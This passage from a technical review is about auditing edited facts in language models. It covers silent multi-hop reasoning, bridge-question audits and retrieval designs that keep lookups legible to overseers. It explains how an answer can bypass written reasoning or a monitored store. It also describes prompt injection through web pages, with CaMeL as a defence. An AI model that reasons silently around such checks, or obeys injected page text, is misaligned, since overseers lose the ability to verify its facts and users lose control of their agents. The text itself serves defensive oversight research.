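The edited models had at most 14 billion parameters. If larger models couldn't chain facts silently, an overseer could find the facts behind a conclusion by reading the written reasoning. For many kinds of fact, large models used to be nearly unable to do this. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, excluded questions that models could answer by association. The best models at the time silently chained facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Citizenship may therefore be an unusually easy test. A question about who was prime minister in the year the Veldan Bridge opened would have been much harder.

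In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models with their reasoning turned off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed those that a model could answer without following every link. In one version, the model had to recall all the facts, and the researchers kept only chains whose facts it knew individually. In another, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among 16 similar decoy chains.

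DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models chained two facts from the prompt 100% of the time, but two facts from memory 37–64% of the time. With four or more facts from memory, they scored at most 12%. Accuracy on facts from the prompt also fell, to 4–29% at six facts. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and memory, accuracy on six facts was 36–71%.

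OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can go further from memory. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, asked it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The question identified the inventor only as the person who gave a city's airport its name. Subramani then made the city harder to identify, one step at a time:

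| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The models' interface reported no hidden reasoning on any of the 540 answers from each model. The study is small, with 24 handmade questions and 20 to 50 answers per question, and Subramani calls it unsystematic. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question, and the differences in the table are too large to be noise.

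Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design helps. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so it can work out the bridge on one pass and look up the next fact on another. Zhang and colleagues found that looping let their small model chain facts that the ordinary version could not. If this is right, a looped model would have less trouble with a bridge that arrives late or in an awkward form, and an edit might affect more of its reasoning. Neither Subramani nor Detkov and colleagues edited any facts, so the effect on edits remains a guess.

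### Auditing an edited fact

Asking a model for a fact doesn't show which version of the fact its reasoning uses. An overseer who has edited or retrained a model should therefore ask bridge questions as well.

A model can fail a bridge question for reasons unrelated to the edit. Before the edit, the overseer should check that the model can answer the same question with the old fact, and that it knows the head of state of Japan. Shi reports that on Qwen2.5-7B, 37% of the chains that passed the first check survived fine-tuning and 81% survived LEGIBLE.

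It also helps to record the wrong answers. These are the possible results for Lena Hart:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The emperor of Japan | The reasoning used the new fact |
| The king of Norway | The reasoning used the old fact |
| Japan | The model repeated the edited word |
| Someone else | The chain broke, or the edit damaged a neighbouring fact |

Each edit needs more than one bridge question, since a model may have a shortcut for a common one. Questions about the capital, currency and official language of Hart's country would each test the same bridge with a different second fact.

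The overseer should ask for an immediate answer and then ask again with written reasoning, because the two answers can disagree. For example, a model that writes "Hart is a citizen of Japan" will probably go on to name the emperor, but the same model may name the king of Norway when it answers immediately. The written reasoning accurately explains the answer it comes with, but someone who read only the reasoned answers would wrongly conclude that the old fact was gone. An agent may make many small decisions without writing anything about them, and the old fact could still affect those decisions.

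Developers who try to remove a fact need the same check. A model that refuses to name Hart's country might still name its head of state, capital or currency, and anyone who asked for all three could work out the country.

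## Building systems that keep lookup and reasoning apart

An overseer who edits a fact in a model's weights has to check whether the model reasons with the old version or the new one. A developer can avoid some of that work by building a system that retrieves its facts through a channel people can monitor. Designs differ in how much of the channel an overseer can read and how easily the model can answer without using it.

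### Choosing the evidence before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, made the model commit to its evidence before writing:

1. The model copies out the relevant spans of the source documents, which can be shorter than a sentence. Software finds each span in the documents and discards any that aren't there.
2. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence it will write.
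3. It writes one sentence at a time, using one group of spans and the sentences it has already written.

The spans in a group then serve as the sentence's citation. The researchers compared this with a standard prompt that has the model cite whole documents as it writes. Both methods used Gemini Pro, and human judges checked the results:

| Task | Citation method | Sentences fully supported | Seconds to check |
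|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 |
| | Spans chosen first | 79.9% | 22 |
| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 |
| | Spans chosen first | 94.4% | 35 |

Checking was faster because the judges had less to read. For answers to questions, the cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for whole documents.

The lower support on news summaries comes partly from the model using text outside the marked spans. In about 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences, the spans supported part of the sentence, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as a span or in the one next to it. The model could pick up those details because its prompt contained the documents with the spans marked, instead of the spans alone. Removing the surrounding text would prevent this, but a span such as "opened to traffic in 1931" is hard to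 use without the words that name the bridge.

Information from earlier spans can also reach the model through the sentences already written, but those sentences help the text hold together. About 30% of the sentences the researchers examined were more cohesive when the model had access to the earlier ones, mostly because it referred back to people and things more naturally.

The method is slower than writing in one go because it calls the model several times, and a bad choice of spans affects everything after it. Hirsch and colleagues' 2026 repair to AI-Q applies a similar idea to a team of agents by replacing an agent's notes with raw extracts from web pages.

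#### Hiding the question from the use step

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) separates the steps more strictly. In one of its puzzles, the context includes the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. A selection step takes the context and the question and picks out those two facts. An inference step is then given only the two facts, without the question, and derives that Emily is afraid of mice. The system adds this conclusion to the context and can repeat both steps for longer chains of reasoning.

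The inference step can't guess an answer and ignore the facts, because it isn't given the question. At first the selection step wrote out the facts it chose, and it often made them up. This was fixed by having the model score every fact in the context and taking the highest-scoring one. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), also restricts the selection step to statements from the context.

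On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.75% right when lookup and reasoning were kept apart, and 41.32% when it wrote out its reasoning freely. A model 40 times larger got 44.03% with free reasoning. The models date from 2021, and the puzzles were short and contained every fact needed, so the gain may not carry over to current models or open questions.

The inference step can still use knowledge stored in the model's weights. If the selection step had picked only "Emily is a wolf", the inference step could have supplied a fear based on what the model learned about wolves in training. That kind of error is easy to spot here because the puzzle's fact about mice is odd, but it wouldn't be if the fact were ordinary.

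### Keeping facts in a database

Staged writing limits the text that reaches the model but doesn't change the facts stored in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the weights. They trained models from scratch on Wikipedia, after software had marked specific facts in the text and copied them into a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value. These systems are now called *limited memory language models*.

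Here is how such a model would look up the Veldan Bridge:

1. It writes "The Veldan Bridge opened in" and then a special marker that begins a lookup.
2. It writes a query with the entity "Veldan Bridge" and the relation "opening year".
3. Software finds the database entry whose wording is closest in meaning to the query. If the match is good enough, it returns the value, 1931.
4. The value goes into the context, and the model finishes the sentence with "1931".

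The training text contains lookups in the same form, and the training loss skips the returned values:

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over all tokens except returned values

Ordinary training penalises a model for failing to predict "1931", which pushes it to store the year in its weights. Here, training penalises the model for a wrong query but not for failing to predict the returned value, so the model learns what to ask for. It is still penalised for failing to predict the "1931" in the sentence itself, but it can copy the year from the lookup.

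Zhao and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones trained on the same text. One test measured the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supported, and the other asked the model to complete a factual statement:

| Model | Biographies, ordinary | Biographies, database | Completion, ordinary | Completion, database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10.7% | 20.6% | 41.2% | 54.6% |
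| Llama 2, 176 million | 10.1% | 30.6% | 46.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14.4% | 23.9% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 14.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% | 58.1% |

Meta's own Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0% and 60.5%, only slightly better than the largest database model. The comparison somewhat favors the small models because they had trained only on Wikipedia, which suits both tests.

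#### Deleting an entry

To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used a standard set of facts about 200 invented authors and removed the database entries for 5% of the data, which took no retraining. A statistical test then couldn't distinguish the model's answers about the deleted authors from those of a model that had never trained on them, though this doesn't prove that nothing remained. Deletion didn't harm the model's other abilities, whereas a leading method that removes facts by changing the weights did some harm.

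The model will keep trying to look up an entry after it has been deleted. If the database also contains a Velden Bridge, the software may return that bridge's year instead. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested search by meaning on facts worded almost identically, such as how strongly one drug inhibits two different proteins. The search ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time. A system that switched to exact matching on the subject and relation when the candidates looked too similar was right every time. An overseer who plans to delete facts should therefore prefer exact matching, at least for names that are easy to confuse.

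#### Queries nobody can read

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with a vector. When the model begins a lookup, software takes the model's internal state at that point and finds the stored text with the nearest vector. The stored texts are readable and linked to their source documents, so an overseer can read what was retrieved, but not the query.

The researchers also trained a version that writes each query as a plain question, which shows what readable queries cost. Both models have 360 million parameters:

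| | Vector query | Written question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about obscure entities (PopQA) | 50.6% | 43.2% |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| Time to form a query | 2.2 ms | 28.6 ms |

The 21.7% is about what GPT-4o mini scores on the same test. So making the queries readable lowers the score a lot here, at least when they are written this way.

An unreadable query makes errors harder to diagnose. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved "Bob Woodward", who wrote a different book with the same title from the one the question meant. We can't tell from the log whether the query was for the wrong book or the search returned the wrong entry.

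Feldman and colleagues read 100 of the model's answers about obscure entities, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 cases the lookup returned the wrong text, and in 12 the model never looked up the fact it needed. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. Only one error came from misusing a correct result. That isn't much evidence of good reasoning, because once the model had the correct result, it only had to repeat a name.

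Forcing a lookup before every answer helped overall, but it corrected 101 answers and spoiled 63.

#### Adding lookups to an existing model

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models instead of training from scratch. They used about 37,000 paragraphs written from YAGO, a public database of 109 million facts. Each of 99 relations, such as a city's population, has its own token, so every query is readable and the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. The database returns a value with a short description, or a signal that the lookup failed. The researchers made 10% of lookups fail during training to teach the model to continue from memory. The model is therefore designed to bypass the database when a lookup fails, but the log records when this happens.

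On PopQA, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) rose from 16.4% to 78.6% and the largest (8 billion) from 27.3% to 80.6%, so size made little difference once the models could look facts up. Putting all the database's facts about the entity into the prompt instead gave 54–59%. These scores aren't comparable with CO-LMLM's, because the researchers replaced ambiguous names in the questions with full Wikipedia titles, which would prevent mistakes like the one about *Rage*.

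Crespin and colleagues report that KARLA also beat the prompt method on biographies, but their figures show the prompt method slightly ahead at three of the four model sizes. KARLA did make more claims per biography.

The descriptions may also contain the answers. Without them, KARLA's PopQA scores fell by 13 to 23 points. The researchers think that descriptions help the model plan its lookups, which is plausible. But a description such as "1920 film by Lloyd Ingraham" would also let the model name the director without a lookup.

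### Recording where each value came from

An agent that reads web pages and then acts on them has another problem. The pages enter the same context as the user's instructions, and the model may treat their text as instructions too. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL that keeps them apart. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when the Veldan Bridge opened and email the year to the county archivist:

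1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that searches for the bridge, extracts a year, finds the archivist's address and sends the email.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the search results and fills in the year.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. For example, the policy might require the address to come from the user's own contacts.

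Text on a web page can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for a system without them.

Some tasks, such as working through a to-do list in a shared document, don't suit this design because the next step depends on what the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that can choose its steps as it goes, while untrusted text stays in variables that it can't read directly. The planner can query another model about that text, but the replies are limited to a fixed set, such as yes or no.

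The records show an overseer where a value might have come from, but not which source the model used. If the second model reads ten pages and extracts a year, the year's record lists all ten. The record also leaves out the model's weights, so if the second model ignores the pages and produces 1931 from its weights, the interpreter will still trace the year to the search results. And if a page gives a false year, the record will correctly show where the year came from, but not that it is false.

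### Testing for a bypass

One test works on all of these designs. The overseer picks a fact that the system answers correctly, deletes it from the store and asks again. They then restore the fact with a different but plausible value and ask once more. This is value substitution applied to the store:

| Answer after deletion | Answer after changing 1931 to 1947 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
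| No answer | 1947 | The answer depended on the stored fact |
| 1931 | 1947 | The system prefers the store but has another source |
| 1931 | 1931 | The answer bypassed the store |
| Another year | 1947 | After the deletion, the system guessed or fetched a similar entry |

CO-LMLM's store has a separate entry for each marked piece of text, so a well-known fact may appear in it many times. To remove the fact, the overseer has to delete every copy.

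Researchers have run a cruder version of the deletion test by switching off the whole store:

| System | Test | Store on | Store off | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory model, 382 million parameters | Biographies | 31.9% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| | Completion | 58.1% | 38.5% | 52.0% |
| CO-LMLM, 360 million | PopQA | 46.5% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| | Completion | 47.4% | 27.4% | 46.3% |
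| KARLA, 4 billion | PopQA | 80.9% | 24.7% | 23.4% |

With the store off, the first two systems score lower than ordinary models, as expected if training kept facts out of their weights. But they still complete many statements correctly. Some of these statements are probably easy to guess from the wording, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some facts remain in the weights. Facts can also end up in the weights when the software fails to mark them in the training text. In a sample of 723 facts, CO-LMLM's software missed 19.

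By contrast, KARLA scores about the same as the original model when its store is off, because fine-tuning taught it to look facts up without making it forget any. KARLA is therefore better suited to updating facts than to removing them, since a model that had already memorised a private address could still give it out after someone deleted it from the database.

KARLA handles changed facts well without retraining. Crespin and colleagues gave each of 400 entities all the facts of another entity of the same type, as if Paris had London's population and area. When asked about the changed facts, the 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the new value 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the same base model with the changed facts in its prompt. For the most popular quarter of the entities, where memory is probably strongest, the figures were 95.6% and 77.8%.

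*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a gate estimates, for each question, whether the retrieved answer is correct. If the gate accepts the answer, the system copies it exactly. Otherwise, the model answers without it. One of the gate's inputs is the probability the model assigns to the stored answer, which could be a problem for corrections. If the stored date for a bridge's opening is corrected to 1932 but the model assigns a high probability to 1931, the gate may reject the correction. An overseer should therefore test the gate on corrected facts as well as new ones.

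Lu and colleagues kept the store separate from the component that weighs the system's other sources. They point out that if this component trains while the store is empty, it learns to ignore the store. An overseer therefore can't assume that a lookup matters just because the design includes it.

The test needs small changes for the other designs. In staged writing, the overseer should change the words around a chosen span and see whether the sentence changes too. In an agent like CaMeL, they should change the year on the web page and check that the extracted year changes to match.

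### What a narrow channel leaves out

A single looked-up value is easy to check, but some facts don't fit in one value. If the Veldan Bridge opened to pedestrians in 1930 and to traffic in 1931, a database that stores only one opening year has to omit the other. When a relation has several values in YAGO, KARLA picks one at random, which is fine for naming one of Elvis Presley's awards but not for listing them all. Adding a new kind of relation requires more training.

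Retrieving whole passages sometimes works better than querying a database. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with GPT-2 models of 355 million parameters, an ordinary model given four Wikipedia articles completed 75.8% of statements correctly, while the database model completed 58.7%. On biographies, the database model did better, scoring 23.9% to the ordinary model's 20.1%. Developers can also combine the two methods. Adding retrieved passages to CO-LMLM raised its SimpleQA score from 21.7% to 27.8%, but the overseer then has to work out which passages the model used.

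Summaries also limit what reaches the model, but they are riskier because readers can't see what was left out. Zahn and Chana found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about 7,000 facts perfectly when all the facts were in its prompt. When it had only a summary of 2,000 facts, about one thirty-seventh of the original length, it answered 40% of questions correctly and responded that it didn't have the information for the rest. Losing instructions caused more trouble. After three rounds of summarising a long conversation, only 46% of a project's rules remained, and the model broke the missing ones without any sign that they were gone.

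Even a complete and readable log doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. In another of Creswell and colleagues' puzzles, the question is what colour Greg is, and the context includes the fact that Greg is a lion. The model selected two facts, that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white. It inferred that lions are white, and then that Greg is white. This is the correct answer to the puzzle, but one white lion is weak evidence that lions in general are white.

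The researchers point out that if the context had also mentioned a green lion, a reader could see which lion the model had relied on and decide whether to trust the answer. But the green lion wouldn't appear in the model's reasoning, so the reader would have to check the facts the model didn't select.
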